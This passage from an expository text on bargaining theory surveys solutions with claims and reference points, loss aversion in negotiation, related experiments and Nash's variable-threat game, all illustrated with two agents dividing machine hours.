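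Bossert therefore introduced an extended solution, which María del Carmen Marco also studied. It lowers all payoffs from the claims at the same rate, but stops lowering a party's payoff once that payoff reaches the disagreement level. The other parties' payoffs keep falling until the outcome is feasible. In the first example, A gets 100 hours and B gets nothing. In the second, the two large claimants get 50 each and the small one gets nothing. When the parties divide a fixed number of hours, the extended solution is the constrained equal losses rule.

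B is indifferent between accepting an offer of zero and walking away. The extension gives B only the minimum formally needed for its consent, but an agent with a small but valid claim might reasonably expect more.

Karos (2015) also proves, in *Stable partitions for games with non-transferable utility and externalities*, that no solution can always keep everyone at or above d and meet another fairness condition, that no party's claim is satisfied while another's goes unmet. Suppose one party claims 2, the other claims 0, and they have 1 to share. The second party must get at least 0, which satisfies its claim, but the first can't get 2. The conflict comes from a party that claims no more than its disagreement payoff, so it is not a serious objection to the extended solution.

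### A change of units

Changing the units of one agent's utility can change the claim-egalitarian division of hours but not the proportional one. Suppose we count two units of utility for each hour B gets, and still one for each of A's. B's claim becomes 120 units, the same as A's. The proportional solution still meets 5/9 of each claim, so A gets 66.7 hours and B gets 33.3. The claim-egalitarian solution now takes 53.3 units from each agent's claim, which is 53.3 hours for A but only 26.7 for B. Its division moves from 80 and 20 hours to 66.7 and 33.3.

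It coincides with the proportional division here only because the two claims are now equal. With still smaller units for B it moves further.

| Units of utility per hour for B | Proportional: hours for A and B | Claim-egalitarian: hours for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 and 33.3 | 80 and 20 |
| 2 | 66.7 and 33.3 | 66.7 and 33.3 |
| 3 | 66.7 and 33.3 | 60 and 40 |
| 10 | 66.7 and 33.3 | 47.3 and 52.7 |

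In the last row, B gets more hours than A, although B's promise is half as large and nothing about the machines or the work has changed. If the agents report their own utilities, each has a reason to use small units.

In Herrero's restatement, Bossert's theorem for the extended solution keeps weak Pareto optimality, symmetry and strong monotonicity, but replaces scale invariance with translation invariance, which allows changes to the zero point of a utility scale but not to the size of its units. The theorem also requires that payoffs lie between the disagreement point d and the claims point c, and that outcomes outside those bounds have no influence on the solution.

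Dependence on units is a defect only if the units are arbitrary. If both agents accept that an hour is worth twice as much to B as to A, because B's jobs are more urgent, then it is reasonable to count B's lost hours double, which a scale-invariant solution cannot do. The claim-egalitarian solution needs a common measure of loss that neither party controls. Hours and money are two such measures, but neither necessarily reflects what the parties lose.

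### Unused gains

*Efficient solutions for bargaining problems with claims* (1994), a working paper by Marco, notes that the proportional and extended claim-egalitarian solutions can both leave some gains from cooperation unused. This happens because each solution moves along a fixed path and stops as soon as one party can go no further.

Suppose a third agent, C, was promised 45 hours on a separate set of machines. Those machines have exactly 45 hours available, and A and B can't use them, so neither gains if C gets less. All three negotiate a single agreement. The shortage of hours for A and B limits the proportional solution to 5/9 of every claim, so C gets 25 hours and 20 go unused. The claim-egalitarian solution gives each agent 40 hours less than their claim, so C gets 5 hours and 40 go unused.

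Weak Pareto optimality permits this because no change would make all three better off. The problem can't occur with two parties if the feasible set is convex and neither party claims more than it could get. If one party could then gain without the other losing, the two could share the gain and both be better off.

Marco repairs the solutions by extending them lexicographically. Each extension follows the original path until some party's payoff can rise no further, then holds that payoff fixed and continues with the other parties. The lexicographic proportional solution leaves A and B at 66.7 and 33.3 hours and raises C to 45. The lexicographic claim-egalitarian solution leaves A and B at 80 and 20 hours and also raises C to 45. Herrero (1994) gave new axiomatic characterisations of the lexicographic claim-egalitarian solution in *Bargaining with reference points-bargaining with claims*.

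Unlike the plain proportional solution, the lexicographic version violates strong monotonicity. Suppose a software update lets all three agents use all 145 hours. The plain solution would raise A to 77.3 hours, B to 38.7 and C from 25 to 29. The lexicographic version would give A and B the same amounts but cut C from 45 to 29, so C would have a reason to block the update.

For a single dispute the lexicographic version is clearly better, because agents who see 20 idle hours would reopen the agreement. The choice is harder if the parties can affect what is feasible later, because C will be willing to share its machines if the rule leaves their time unused today, but will want to keep them separate if it can use them fully.

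### A starting point derived from the claims

Herrero (1997), in *Endogenous reference points and the adjusted proportional solution for bargaining problems*, starts the line at a point t derived from the claims instead of at d. This gives the adjusted proportional solution. As Gerber defines it, party i's entry in t is the most i could get if everyone else received their claims in full, or i's disagreement payoff if that is higher. The amount left for i after the others' full claims is i's minimal right, which with two parties is what the other concedes under the contested garment rule.

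B concedes 40 hours and A concedes none, so t is (40, 0), and the solution moves from there towards (120, 60). The remaining 60 hours cover 3/7 of what each agent still claims, which gives A 74.3 hours and B 25.7. If we cut A's claim to 100 to respect Chun and Thomson's limit, A gets 70 hours and B gets 30, which is also the contested garment division.

The new starting point reduces the role of d. A disagreement payoff of 20 hours for A would raise A's share from 66.7 to 70 under the proportional solution, but it has no effect here because A's minimal right is already 40. The claims now affect the outcome twice, because they also determine the starting point. If B's promise were for 80 hours, A's minimal right would fall to 20, so B would gain both from its larger claim and from A's lower starting point.

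The adjusted solution satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, so by Chun and Thomson's theorem it must violate strong monotonicity. A larger feasible set can raise A's minimal right and move the starting point in A's favour, even if the parties would never choose the added outcomes.

### Whose claims count

All these solutions take c as given, so Gerber's two conditions, that claims are credible or verifiable and that every party agrees they matter, must be checked before any formula is applied. In the proof of Chun and Thomson's theorem, rescaling turns each claim into 1 and symmetry then requires equal treatment of the two claims, even if one rests on a signed contract and the other on a hopeful estimate.

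Theorists have given the claims point c several meanings. Albizuri and colleagues describe it as a record of earlier commitments that the parties can no longer honour in full. Herrero (1998) speaks of founded expectations, which may come from previous agreements or circumstances. In related models, the same kind of point can represent rights, needs, demands or aspirations. People who would accept a right as binding may well reject an aspiration, but the model is welfarist, so the solution must be the same whatever c stands for.

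Herrero regards this loss of information as a basic difficulty, because what people consider just varies with the nature of the problem. She reformulated the theory in terms of goods, with each party claiming amounts of particular commodities, and asked what would justify looking only at utilities. One sufficient condition is that first handing out the goods that only one party wants would not change the allocation of the other goods. Given this condition and a technical assumption about equivalent allocations, only S, d and c can matter. The condition is stronger than it looks, because it commits the parties to ignoring where their claims came from.

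In the machine-time case, the division depends on whether B accepts A's claim. B can check the record and confirm that the provider promised A 120 hours. But B made no promise to A, unlike labour and management in Chun and Thomson's example, who had made commitments to each other. Suppose B accepts 60 of A's hours as binding and regards the other 60 as a provisional booking. With claims of 60 and 60, the proportional solution gives each agent 50 hours. With claims of 120 and 60, it gives A 66.7 and B 33.3. The agents may therefore agree on the formula and still dispute 16.7 hours, and the model provides no way to resolve a disagreement about the claims point c.

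Karos suggests a way to test claims without relying on the other side's goodwill. In this model, the parties can form different coalitions, and a party bases its claim in one coalition on what it could get in another. The stricter of two tests limits a party's claim to what it would receive in some other arrangement. The party can claim more than it gets now only if it could join another coalition whose other members would not lose by the change. The looser test allows a claim up to the most the party could get in any coalition while leaving its partners their disagreement payoffs. Settlements lead to new claims, which lead to new settlements, and Karos proves that, under fairly general conditions, this process leaves some set of payoffs unchanged.

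Such claims are easier to verify than appeals to fairness, because a rival offer either exists or does not. They are also closer to outside options than to entitlements. Under the stricter test, an agent with many partners could claim a great deal without having been promised anything, and even a genuine promise would support only a small claim if the agent had no other partner.

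## Bargaining solutions built on a feasible reference outcome

A claims point is always infeasible. In *Resolving a Conflict Situation with a Reference Outcome*, Gupta and Livne instead modelled parties bargaining over how to improve on a feasible reference outcome, r.

Last year's wage agreement is a typical feasible reference outcome. Another is a coin toss for an indivisible prize that the parties could also share by taking turns. The toss is feasible and fair, but if both parties are risk-averse, they would prefer a guaranteed share. Gupta and Livne, quoted in Keskin's *Reference Dependence in Bargaining Models*, expect such outcomes to matter because parties who know one exists are less likely to break off talks.

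### The Gupta-Livne solution

A problem now consists of the feasible set S, the disagreement point d and the reference outcome r. The solution starts at r and moves in a straight line towards the ideal point u until it reaches the edge of S:

x = r + λ(u − r), with λ as large as S allows

Suppose the provider of the machines issued a provisional schedule before talks began, with 50 hours for A and 30 for B, leaving 20 of the 100 hours idle. The ideal point is (100, 100), so A is 50 hours short of its ideal and B is 70 short. The idle hours cover a sixth of each gap, which adds 8.3 hours for A and 11.7 for B and gives a settlement of 58.3 and 41.7. B gets more of the idle time because the schedule left it further from its ideal. The promises of 120 and 60 hours affect the settlement only to the extent that the provider followed them when it drew up the schedule.

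Keskin characterizes this solution with five axioms. Weak Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance are familiar from Nash. Restricted monotonicity, adapted from Kalai and Smorodinsky, requires that nobody lose when S grows while d, r and u stay the same. Limited sensitivity to changes in the conflict point allows a change in d to affect the settlement only if it also changes u.

A proof needs this last axiom because equalizing the parties' r and u does not put them in equal positions. We can choose units in which A and B both have a reference payoff of 0 and an ideal payoff of 1, but if talks failed, A would still lose 1 unit (50 hours of scheduled time) and B would lose 0.43 units (30 hours). Symmetry therefore does not apply. Limited sensitivity lets us move d to a point where the two potential losses are equal, provided u does not change, and the argument can then proceed much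 as it does for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

So d matters only through the ideal point. If A could still run 20 hours after talks failed, B could hope for at most 80 hours instead of 100, and the settlement would move slightly, to 60 and 40. L’haridon and Navarro (2025), in *Nash solutions for bargaining problems with a reference point*, reach a stronger conclusion from different axioms. They keep Pareto efficiency, scale invariance and contraction independence, and add two conditions on the reference point, one of them about how loss aversion changes utilities. Any solution that satisfies all five does not depend on d when r is feasible.

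Some evidence suggests that people bargain roughly as the model predicts. Keskin reports a 1990 experiment in which Gupta and Livne found that a previous agreement emerged as a reference outcome and that the final settlements were close to their solution.

### Tempered aspirations

A reference outcome might instead limit what the parties hope for. If B expects at least its scheduled 30 hours, A can't reasonably hope for all 100. *The Tempered Aspirations solution for bargaining problems with a reference point* (Balakrishnan, Gomez and Vohra, 2011) sets each party's aspiration at the most it could get while everyone else received their reference payoffs, which is 70 hours for A and 50 for B. The solution is the furthest feasible point on the line from d to the point where both parties get their aspirations. The aspirations total 120 hours, so the 100 available cover five sixths of each, and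 A and B again get 58.3 and 41.7.

The two solutions always agree when two parties face a straight frontier, but they can differ if the frontier has a kink. Suppose B can't use more than 60 hours. B's ideal payoff then falls from 100 to 60, which changes the Gupta-Livne settlement to 62.5 hours for A and 37.5 for B. The tempered aspirations solution does not change, because B's tempered aspiration was only 50. That seems the better response, since the limit rules out only divisions that would leave A with less than 40 hours, well below the 50 it already had on the schedule.

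With three parties, however, the tempered aspirations solution can violate the premise that everyone should do at least as well as at r. If a third agent, C, shares the same 100 hours and the schedule gives A 60 hours and the other two 10 each, their aspirations are 80, 30 and 30, which total 140. Scaling these down to fit gives A 57.1 hours and the others 21.4 each, so A would rather keep the schedule. The Gupta-Livne solution gives A 63.6 hours and the others 18.2 each. It never leaves a party below r, because it starts at r and only increases each party's payoff. With two parties and a convex feasible set, neither solution has this problem.

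Balakrishnan and colleagues note that their solution is also a version of Chun and Thomson's proportional solution in which the claims come from within the model. Here the claims point is (70, 50). These are claims only in a weak sense, since no one promised A 70 hours. But they are easy to check once both agents accept r, and neither can raise its claim by inventing a promise.

### Anchors and aspirations

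*Between anchors and aspirations* (Karagözoğlu, Keskin and Özcan Tok, 2019) combines the two ideas. Its solutions run from an anchor, the point where bargaining starts, towards a point of aspirations. Two parameters, each ranging from 0 to 1, measure how strongly the reference point r pulls the anchor away from the disagreement point d and how strongly r moderates the aspirations. When the first parameter is one half, the anchor is midway between d and r.

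| Weight of r in the anchor | Weight of r in the aspirations | Anchor | Aspirations | Hours for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 (Kalai-Smorodinsky) |
| 1 | 0 | 50 and 30 | 100 and 100 | 58.3 and 41.7 (Gupta-Livne) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 70 and 50 | 58.3 and 41.7 (tempered aspirations) |
| ½ | ½ | 25 and 15 | 85 and 75 | 55 and 45 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 and 30 | 70 and 50 | 60 and 40 |

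When both weights are 1, r replaces d, and A and B split the idle hours equally. Every combination of weights gives A between 50 and 60 hours. So once A and B accept the schedule, any disagreement about how to use it affects at most 10 hours.

The family could help describe actual bargaining, because an experimenter could estimate the weights from observed settlements. It is less useful to an arbitrator, who would need a reason to choose one pair of weights over another.

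### Reference functions

In all these models somebody has to supply r. In 1981 Thomson proposed calculating the reference point from the problem itself, by means of a reference function. Keskin gives several examples:

- The point of minimal expectations gives each party what it would get at the efficient outcome that is best for the other. For A and B this is (0, 0).
- The point of minimal compromise lies midway between the two parties' favourite efficient outcomes, at (50, 50).
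- The centre of gravity of the feasible set is (33.3, 33.3).

Thomson then applied a modified Nash solution, which maximises the product of gains over the reference point instead of over d. But A and B have identical positions in S and d, so every reference point on this list gives them equal payoffs, and the solution is again 50 each.

Gerber extended the approach to problems with claims, so that the function can also use the claims point c. One of her families places the reference point somewhere on the line between disagreement and the claims:

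g = αd + (1 − α)c, with α between 0 and 1

Starting from g, all parties gain or lose the same amount of utility until they reach the edge of S. The rule is the egalitarian solution when α = 1 and the claim-egalitarian solution when α = 0. For promises of 120 and 60 hours, the settlements are as follows.

| α | Reference point | Change for each agent | Hours for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | +50 | 50 and 50 |
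| 3/4 | 30 and 15 | +27.5 | 57.5 and 42.5 |
| 1/2 | 60 and 30 | +5 | 65 and 35 |
| 4/9 | 66.7 and 33.3 | 0 | 66.7 and 33.3 |
| 1/4 | 90 and 45 | −17.5 | 72.5 and 27.5 |
| 0 | 120 and 60 | −40 | 80 and 20 |

At α = 4/9 the reference point is on the boundary of S, so there is nothing left to gain or lose, and the settlement is the proportional solution. The value of α that gives the proportional solution differs between problems, so the proportional solution is not a member of this family, although its outcome always matches that of some member.

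Some values of α give a party more than its claim or less than its disagreement payoff. If A was promised 120 hours and B only 10, then α = 1 gives B 50 hours, five times its claim, and α = 0 gives B minus 5. B gets between zero and 10 hours only if α is between about 0.09 and 0.27. Gerber avoids this by holding a party's payoff fixed once it reaches d or c, as Bossert did for the claim-egalitarian solution.

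Gerber also defined Nash-type solutions, which maximise the product of gains over g, and proportional-type solutions, in which the reference function supplies both a starting point and a direction. The proportional-type solutions include Chun and Thomson's proportional solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Herrero's adjusted solution. Gerber showed that they all satisfy the same axioms, restated in terms of the reference function.

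The parties are therefore arguing about α. A wants it to be 0 and B wants it to be 1, and the difference is worth 30 hours to each of them. Gerber does not argue for any particular function, and conjectures that no reasonable set of axioms would single one out. Theorems about settlements rely heavily on efficiency, but it is little help here because a reference point need not be efficient, or even feasible.

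### Where the reference outcome comes from

In *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, Vartiainen (2007) derives the settlement and the reference point together. The motivating example is two roommates negotiating household rules in the only available apartment in town. If they fail to agree, they still have to live together, and nobody can say what pattern of behaviour will emerge. The problem therefore has a feasible set but no disagreement point.

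Vartiainen's solution chooses two feasible points, a settlement s and a reference outcome r, to maximise

(s₁ − r₁) × (s₂ − r₂)

where s is at least as good as r for both. Vartiainen proved that this is the only method that satisfies versions of Nash's four conditions adapted to pairs of outcomes. One can think of the negotiation as narrowing the options to two, at which point the roommates unanimously choose s.

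For A and B, the method selects (0, 0) as the reference outcome and (50, 50) as the settlement. Suppose instead that the roommates' possible payoffs fill a less symmetric region, with corners at (0, 20), (40, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100). The method selects (0, 20) as the reference outcome because it has the lowest total payoff and so leaves the most to gain. Dividing the remaining 80 units equally gives a settlement of (40, 60).

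The second roommate does better only because the region's worst corner is less bad for that person. If a new household rule became possible under which both got nothing, the reference outcome would move to (0, 0) and the settlement to (50, 50), so the first roommate would gain 10 units from a rule that neither wants. Deriving r from the feasible set prevents the parties from asserting a convenient reference point, but it gives them a reason to add bad outcomes to the set.

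The derived reference point also depends on the choice of axioms. Vartiainen mentions an alternative, similar to Kalai and Smorodinsky's approach, that draws a line between the best and worst payoffs each party could get. In the original region, it gives a reference outcome of (13.3, 13.3) and a settlement of (50, 50). Keskin describes another method, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proposed in 2018, that calculates r from the ideal point and a measure of each party's bargaining power. The parties would then have to agree on who is more powerful, which may be no easier than agreeing on r.

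Vartiainen's objection to reference functions applies to most of these models. Many functions are compatible with the same axioms, and the choice among them affects the settlement. In the machine-time case, if A persuaded the provider to change the provisional schedule from 50 and 30 hours to 60 and 20, the Gupta-Livne settlement would move from 58.3 and 41.7 to 66.7 and 33.3. The settlement shifts by 8.3 hours for a 10-hour shift in the schedule, and this ratio approaches one as the schedule leaves fewer hours idle. An arbitrary r therefore does little to reduce the conflict and mostly moves it to the earlier argument over the schedule.

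An old agreement is less arbitrary, because both parties agreed to it and neither can change it now. But if each settlement becomes the next reference outcome, a concession today also weakens a party's position in later rounds. Suppose A and B settle on 58.3 and 41.7, and next month 120 hours are available. The Gupta-Livne solution then gives them 67.1 and 52.9. A's lead falls only from 16.7 hours to 14.3, so B would have had good reason to hold out for more in the first month. Karagözoğlu and Keskin (2018), in *Endogenous Reference Points in Bargaining*, go further and let the parties choose their reference points strategically.

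Keskin raises a related problem with using these models to explain behaviour. A researcher who can choose r after seeing a settlement can explain almost any settlement. A fair test has to fix r beforehand, from a contract or record that the parties could see when they began to bargain.

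## Loss aversion and reference points in the bargainers' preferences

Gupta and Livne's solution and its relatives add a reference outcome to the description of a negotiation without changing the parties' preferences. A reference point can also be part of those preferences. If A expected 40 hours, getting 35 may bother it more than getting 45 would please it. Such a reference point affects even Nash's solution, because it changes the payoffs.

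Shalev (1997), in *Loss Aversion and Bargaining*, gives a party with reference point r the following utility from a payoff x:

- x, if x is at least r
- x − λ(r − x), if x is below r

The coefficient λ measures loss aversion. Gains and losses count equally at λ = 0, while at λ = 1 each unit below r matters twice as much as a unit above it. Many other papers report the total weight on a loss, so Shalev's λ of 1 corresponds to a coefficient of 2 in those papers. Shalev cites 1992 experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found a median coefficient of 2.25.

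Shalev converts every payoff with this formula, applies the Nash solution to the converted problem, and converts the result back.

### One loss-averse party

In the machine-time case, suppose only A is loss-averse, with λ = 1 and r = 40. An impasse leaves A 40 hours below its reference point, so its utility there is −40. If A gets x hours and x is at least 40, the Nash product is

(x + 40) × (100 − x)

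This expression peaks at x = 30, so it falls from 40 hours upwards. Below 40 hours, A's utility is 2x − 40, and the product becomes 2x × (100 − x), which rises up to 40. The product is therefore largest when A gets 40 hours and B gets 60. Without loss aversion, A would have received 50.

Loss aversion affects A's concessions in two opposite ways. It makes an impasse worse for A, which pushes A to concede. It also makes each hour below 40 harder to give up, so A stops conceding at 40. Other reference points change the relative strength of these effects.

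| A's reference point | A's utility from an impasse | Hours for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 and 50 |
| 20 | −20 | 40 and 60 |
| 33.3 | −33.3 | 33.3 and 66.7 |
| 40 | −40 | 40 and 60 |
| 50 | −50 | 50 and 50 |
| 70 | −70 | 50 and 50 |

High expectations do not help A. With a reference point of 70, every likely settlement is a loss for A, so all its relevant payoffs lie on the steeper part of its utility function. This amounts to measuring them in different units, which does not change the Nash solution. A does worst with a modest reference point of about a third of the hours.

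### Expectations that come true

In the table, r comes from outside the model. Shalev treats reference points as expectations formed from experience, norms of fairness and social custom, and asks which ones could last. The first requirement is that reference points be *self-supporting*, meaning that the settlement matches them. In the machine-time case, any reference point for A between 33.3 and 50 hours meets this requirement, so if A expects 40 hours, it gets 40.

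The second requirement allows for the parties' influence on each other's reference points. Kahneman suggested in 1992 that negotiators send some messages to communicate their own reference point and shift the other side's. Shalev assumes that a party can change its opponent's reference point but not its own, because deceiving oneself is harder than deceiving others. A reference point is *stable* if neither party could gain by changing the other's. An expectation of 40 hours is not stable, since B would gain 5 hours by persuading A to expect 35. B would not want to push A's expectation below 33.3, because A's share would then start to rise again.

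Only one pair of reference points is both self-supporting and stable. When the parties divide a fixed amount and get nothing from an impasse, it gives A the fraction

(1 + λ_B) ÷ (2 + λ_A + λ_B)

With λ_A = 1 and λ_B = 0, A gets 33.3 hours. If A and B are equally loss-averse, each gets 50, as in Nash's solution. Shalev also showed that repeated bargaining leads to the same outcome when each party's reference point is its last settlement plus some influence from the opponent, provided this influence fades over time and neither party uses a strategy plainly inferior to another.

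A bargaining game supports the same division. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns making offers, and the amount they are dividing loses some of its value after each rejection. Shalev counts that shrinkage as a loss, so loss aversion works like impatience in this game. If the hours lose 5 percent of their value after each rejection and A has λ = 1, A acts as though they lose 10 percent. A gets 34.5 hours if it makes the first offer, and its share approaches 33.3 hours as the shrinkage approaches zero.

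The highest offer a party has already refused might seem a more natural reference point, because accepting less later would feel like a loss. Shalev considered this reference point but set it aside because it made the game too hard to analyse. Driesen, Perea ý Monsuwé and Peters (2012), in *Alternating offers bargaining with loss aversion*, later found an equilibrium for it. They again concluded that loss aversion is a disadvantage, since a party's bargaining power falls with its own loss aversion and rises with its opponent's.

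The size of the disadvantage depends on the solution. Driesen, Perea and Peters (2009), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with loss aversion*, proved that this solution has exactly one self-supporting outcome, for any number of parties. In the machine-time case, A gets 41.4 hours and B gets 58.6. If A's reference point is 41.4 hours, its utility runs from −41.4 at an impasse to 100 at its ideal, and 41.4 hours takes A 58.6 percent of the way. B's 58.6 hours are the same percentage of its ideal of 100. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, loss aversion reduces A's share by 8.6 hours, about half the reduction at Shalev's stable outcome.

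In the model of Karagözoğlu and Keskin, two loss-averse parties choose their own reference points at the same time. They know that talks may break down and that, if they don't, an arbitrator will apply an extended Gupta-Livne solution. A higher reference point increases a party's award from the arbitrator but also makes a breakdown more painful, so loss aversion gives each party some reason not to exaggerate.

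### Rational expectations

In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) propose a general theory in which a person's reference point is what they recently and rationally expected, including their own choices. Total utility is the ordinary value of the outcome plus a sense of gain or loss relative to those expectations. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 experiences a loss, whatever they earned before.

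When the outcome is uncertain, a person compares it with each possibility they had in mind. Someone who expected either $0 or $100 and receives $50 feels a gain relative to $0 and a loss relative to $100. When nothing is uncertain, people choose the option with the highest ordinary value, because they foresee the outcome and feel neither gain nor loss.

This implies that if A and B can both predict their settlement, loss aversion should not affect it. Shalev's parties also get what they expect, yet loss aversion leaves A up to 16.7 hours worse off. This is because Shalev's A compares the expected settlement with an impasse that it does not expect and would feel as a loss. In Kőszegi and Rabin's preferred equilibrium, a person instead ranks each plan by how it would feel if they had expected it. Their theory gives loss aversion a larger role in negotiations where a breakdown is a real possibility,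 or where neither side knows how far the other will go.

### Contributions as reference points

Loss aversion does not always weaken a party. *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, by Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, uses almost the same utility function as Shalev in an alternating-offers game, but each party's reference point is the share of the resources it contributed. In equilibrium, a party that contributes more gets more, even though the contributions have no value outside the deal.

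Suppose A contributed 75 of the 100 hours, losses count double for A, and delay reduces payoffs only slightly. Their model gives A 68.8 hours. In Shalev's model, A gets only 50 hours with a reference point of 75 if B is not loss-averse.

The two models differ in how they treat an impasse. In Shalev's, it leaves A 75 hours short, with a utility of −75. Brekke and colleagues measure the reference point as a share of whatever is left, so the loss shrinks along with the amount being divided, and endless disagreement is worth zero. A can then refuse low offers without fearing an impasse any more than before. Their model applies if a party minds an unfair share, and Shalev's applies if it minds going without the hours. In the first case the party benefits from seeming very attached to its reference point, but in the second it would do better to hide how much it has to lose.

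Brekke and colleagues find that loss aversion has no effect when the reference point is an outside option, because nobody accepts less than they could get by leaving.

### Removing the disagreement point

L’haridon and Navarro ask what a solution would look like if loss aversion could not affect it. Their proof that it must ignore the disagreement point d when r is feasible relies on two axioms beyond Nash's:

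- *Equal direction of changes* rules out settlements that raise one party above r and push the other below it.
- *Shalev invariance* requires that converting the payoffs with Shalev's formula not change the settlement.

The provisional schedule of 50 hours for A and 30 for B illustrates why the settlement doesn't depend on the disagreement point d. The schedule is feasible, so an efficient settlement can't leave both agents below it, and equal direction of changes rules out leaving just one below it. Both must therefore get at least their scheduled hours. Shalev's formula leaves payoffs above the schedule unchanged, but it lowers A's payoff from an impasse from 0 to −50 if λ is 1, and to −100 if λ is 2. By Shalev invariance, the settlement must be the same for all three impasse payoffs. The formula also changes the other outcomes below the schedule, but contraction independence lets us disregard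 them.

This result complicates Nash's symmetry axiom, which uses d to decide whether two parties are in the same position. L'haridon and Navarro propose two replacements, which lead to the constrained Nash solution and the r-Nash solution. (Albizuri and colleagues use the first name for a different solution, which treats claims as upper limits.) If we judge symmetry from r, Nash's proof works with r in place of d. The settlement then maximises the product of gains over the schedule, so A and B split the 20 idle hours equally and get 60 and 40.

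Shalev invariance is a strong assumption. In Shalev's model the formula changes the settlement, which is how A loses 10 hours through loss aversion. An arbitrator might reasonably refuse to penalise a party for fearing failure, but negotiators without an arbitrator may well take advantage of that fear.

According to the abstract of an earlier version, on the page for GAINS's *Séminaire d'Olivier L'HARIDON* (2024), no solution satisfies Nash's four axioms and Shalev invariance without depending on the reference point. If efficiency is replaced by the requirement that the parties do no worse than disagreement, exactly one solution remains, which always selects disagreement.

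### Experiments

Estimates of loss aversion suggest that a λ of about 1 is realistic. In *Price Expectations and Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Rutledge, Alladi and Cheung (2022) measured loss aversion with monetary gambles and found that the average participant gave losses about twice the weight of gains. Participants varied a good deal, and 8 percent weighted the two equally while 6 percent gave losses less weight.

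It is less clear what people treat as a loss. Rutledge and colleagues tested Kőszegi and Rabin's theory by giving participants a mug and asking for the lowest price at which they would sell it. There was a 90 percent chance that they would instead have to sell at a fixed price, either 10 cents or 6 Australian dollars. The theory predicts that people who expect 6 dollars will accept less for the mug, because going home without money would feel like a loss. Their asking prices were $0.79 to $2.06 lower, depending on the analysis, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rutledge and colleagues describe earlier tests of the theory as highly mixed. A large replication in 2016 did find one related effect. People with a better chance of keeping a mug valued it $0.95 more, compared with $0.38 in the original experiment.

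The classic evidence from negotiation concerns framing. Bazerman, Magliozzi and Neale (1985) found that people were more likely to reach agreement when the experimenters described the outcomes as gains than as losses. Shalev cites two other studies, from 1985 and 1987, with similar results. Neale co-wrote all three, so they show that the effect recurred but are not independent replications.

According to *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, framing also matters in theory, because Nash's axioms lead to different settlements depending on whether the parties measure gains from the disagreement point or sacrifices from their ideals. When each party's gains are scaled from 0 to 1, a solution that gives the same settlement under both measures must lie between the outcome with the largest total gain and the best outcome with equal gains. In Steinerberger's example, these two outcomes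 are the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

Brekke and colleagues tested their model on 264 students in Oslo. Pairs made alternating offers, and the amount they were dividing shrank by 10 percent after each rejection. In one experiment, each pair divided 80 units and each person had an outside option of 20 or 60. Responders with the larger option received 70 to 75 percent on average, with no significant difference between those who had earned the option in a letter-coding task and those who had received it at random.

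In the other experiment, each person contributed 20 or 60 units to the total. The table shows the average percentage that went to the responder, the person who accepted or rejected the final offer. The last column is calculated from the model's formula, assuming that losses count double.

| Responder's and proposer's contributions | Random | Earned | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.3 |
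| 20 and 60 | 41.0 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| 60 and 20 | 47.7 | 44.9 | 67.1 |
| 60 and 60 | 46.5 | 47.8 | 48.3 |

The model does fairly well when the proposer contributed more, although the difference between random and earned contributions there is only marginally significant (p = 0.07). It does badly when the responder contributed more. The model predicts that those responders would hold out for about two thirds, but they settled for less than half.

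L'Haridon and Navarro (2025), in *Reference-point effects in bargaining*, had 166 participants earn money in tasks before they bargained, so that some pairs started from unequal positions. Unequal earnings reduced support for equal splits, while agreements that changed both parties' positions by the same amount stayed popular. The participants seem to have judged agreements against what they had already earned. They may have disliked losing it, or thought each person was entitled to keep it.

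### A preference is not an obligation

In Shalev's model, A's expectation of 40 hours gives A a reason to resist a lower offer and a stronger reason to avoid an impasse, but it gives B no reason to think A is owed anything. B stops at 40 because A is so reluctant to give up more hours, and B would gladly talk A into expecting 35. If B instead accepts A's recorded promise as an obligation, B has a reason to honour it even if A would hardly notice the shortfall. An AI agent built without loss aversion would lose the protection that comes from reluctance but keep the protection that comes from the promise.

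A disappointed party may also react after the deal by shading, even if the other side does not accept that it owed anything more. Anchoring is a separate effect, because a language model's offers could drift towards the first number it reads even if it has no aversion to losses and recognises no obligation.

Brekke and colleagues assume their bargainers care only about themselves, but the results fit neither pure loss aversion nor a shared norm. Loss-averse responders who had contributed 60 of the 80 units would have held out for more. If both sides had accepted that larger contributions deserve larger shares, proposers would have offered those responders more without being pressed. Brekke and colleagues suggest that people favoured whichever principle suited them. Proposers who had contributed more asked for a proportional division, and those who had contributed less offered an equal one.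 Responders tended to accept either offer because continuing to bargain was risky.

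## Whether solutions with claims still reward threats

Several solutions that use claims still measure gains from the disagreement point d, so a party may benefit from making disagreement worse for the other side. Nash analysed this tactic in 1953 by letting the parties choose what would happen if talks failed.

### The variable-threat game

In this game, each party first commits to an action it will take if talks fail. These actions determine the disagreement point d, and the parties then receive the Nash solution for that d. So each party chooses its action for the effect on the settlement, though neither expects to carry it out.

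Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example with two players. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If neither player can make commitments, both defect and get 3. This is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither can gain by changing only their own action. With (3, 3) as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is (4, 4).

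Player 2 can do better by committing to punish. Player 1's best impasse action is still to defect, so d becomes (−3, 2). The new settlement lies on the line from (4, 4) to (2, 5), which the players can reach by lottery. At the point (4 − 2s, 4 + s), the product of gains is

(7 − 2s) × (2 + s)

This peaks at s = 0.75, where player 1 gets 2.5 and player 2 gets 4.75. Player 1 does worse than if both had defected. The threat lowers player 1's payoff by 1.5 units and raises player 2's by only 0.75.

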